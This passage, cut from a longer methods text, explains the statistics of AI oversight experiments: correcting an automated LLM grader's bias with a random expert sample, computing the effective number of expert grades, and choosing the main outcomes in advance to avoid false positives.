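where *u* varies by task and *w* by expert. A β of 0.4 means that the debate team wins about 60% of the time on a typical task with a typical expert. The *w* term covers experts who consistently prefer the style of one team's work. The makers of *LearnLM* (2024), an AI tutor, similarly used hierarchical regressions because each expert had assessed each system several times.

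### Correcting an automated grader with a small expert sample

An experimenter who can't afford expert grades for every output can have a language model grade all of them and experts grade a random sample. Prediction-powered inference uses the sample to estimate the automated grader's bias and subtract it:

corrected average = automated average − average of (automated grade − expert grade) in the sample

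*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that for right-or-wrong labels, this estimate is unbiased as long as the two samples are independent, whatever their sizes.

Suppose two teams each produce 1,000 reports, one using debate and the other using conversation. Experts grade 50 from each team.

| | Debate | Conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated average | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
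| Automated grader's bias in the expert sample | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Corrected average | 6.5 | 6.4 | 0.1 |

If the gap between automated and expert grades has a standard deviation of 1.2, the corrected difference is 0.1 plus or minus about 0.5, so the experiment hasn't shown that either protocol is better. With 1,000 reports per team, the uncorrected lead of 0.8 in automated grades would still look highly significant.

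The experimenter has to estimate the bias separately for each protocol. Pooling all 100 expert grades would give a single bias estimate of 0.55, and subtracting that from both averages would leave the false lead of 0.8 unchanged. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea by correcting an automated grader for many groups at once, such as answers from the grader's own model family.

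An AI overseer's grades still need correction even when they agree closely with experts' grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which tests on uncorrected 1-to-5 grades gave the most false positives when quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as almost perfect agreement. A likely reason is that a very consistent grader adds little noise, so even a small bias in favour of one protocol becomes statistically significant. For right-or-wrong labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but one setting with a kappa of 0.81 still had a false-positive rate of about 37%.

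Bias can also hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's constructed examples, a new writing style improved feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter. The automated grader favoured long answers and found no difference, even though its intraclass correlation with the human grades was 0.83. If a debate makes reports longer, such a grader could overstate the improvement.

The benefit of the extra automated grades depends on how closely they follow the expert ones. Arawjo uses the formula

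effective number of expert grades = *m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

where *m* is the number of expert grades per protocol, *N* is the total number of outputs and ρ is now the correlation between automated and expert grades. With 50 expert grades and 1,000 outputs:

| ρ² | Effective expert grades |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 81 |
| 0.64 | 128 |

If ρ² is 0.64, even unlimited automated grading can make an estimate from 50 expert grades at most as precise as one from 139 expert grades. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 expert grades per protocol, and advises against using an automated grader if ρ² is below 0.2.

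The experts must grade a random sample. If they grade only the outputs that look suspicious, the estimated bias won't apply to the rest. The experimenter also has to use separate outputs when adjusting the automated grader's instructions, because adjusting them on the expert sample would make the bias look smaller than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests dividing the expert sample between types of response to make the final interval narrower. This is fine as long as outputs are still chosen at random within each type and the analysis accounts for the division. None of these methods can correct a bias that the experts share.

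### Choosing the main outcome in advance

A single oversight experiment can produce many scores, such as the grade of the finished work, recall, precision, weighted recall, kappa and the pass rate at several cutoffs. If two protocols are equally good and the experimenter tests ten independent scores at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. In practice the scores overlap, so the risk is usually smaller, but an experimenter who reports only the best result will still often report a difference that is due to chance.

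The experimenter can correct for multiple tests but will need more data. With perfect grades, testing ten scores at 0.5% each would raise the requirement from 156 judgements per protocol to about 265, and testing two at 2.5% each would raise it to 189. It is usually better to choose one or two main outcomes and label everything else exploratory.

Guha Neogi and colleagues allowed only two confirmatory tests in their study of the research assistant NoeVera. They used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smaller *p*-value with 0.025 and, if that result is significant, the larger with 0.05. Both results were significant, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.016. They ran no confirmatory test on another of their main claims because, with only four scenarios, the smallest *p*-value their test could have produced was 0.125.

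Their confidence intervals came from a hierarchical bootstrap over 48 test tasks. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, after finding in simulations that most types were too narrow. That finding may not apply to this hierarchical bootstrap, but the intervals could be somewhat too narrow.

Comparing many protocols creates the same problem as comparing many scores. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support requests on random sets of 20 requests, and the highest-scoring prompt was an inferior one 43% of the time. An experimenter who tries eight versions of debate should therefore retest the winner on new outputs before comparing it with conversation.

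The plan should fix the statistical model and the rules for excluding overseers, along with any severity weights and pass mark. If the overseer's scores will determine which drafts are published, the main outcome could be the expert grade of the chosen drafts. Leniency, discrimination and noise could be secondary outcomes that help explain any difference between protocols.
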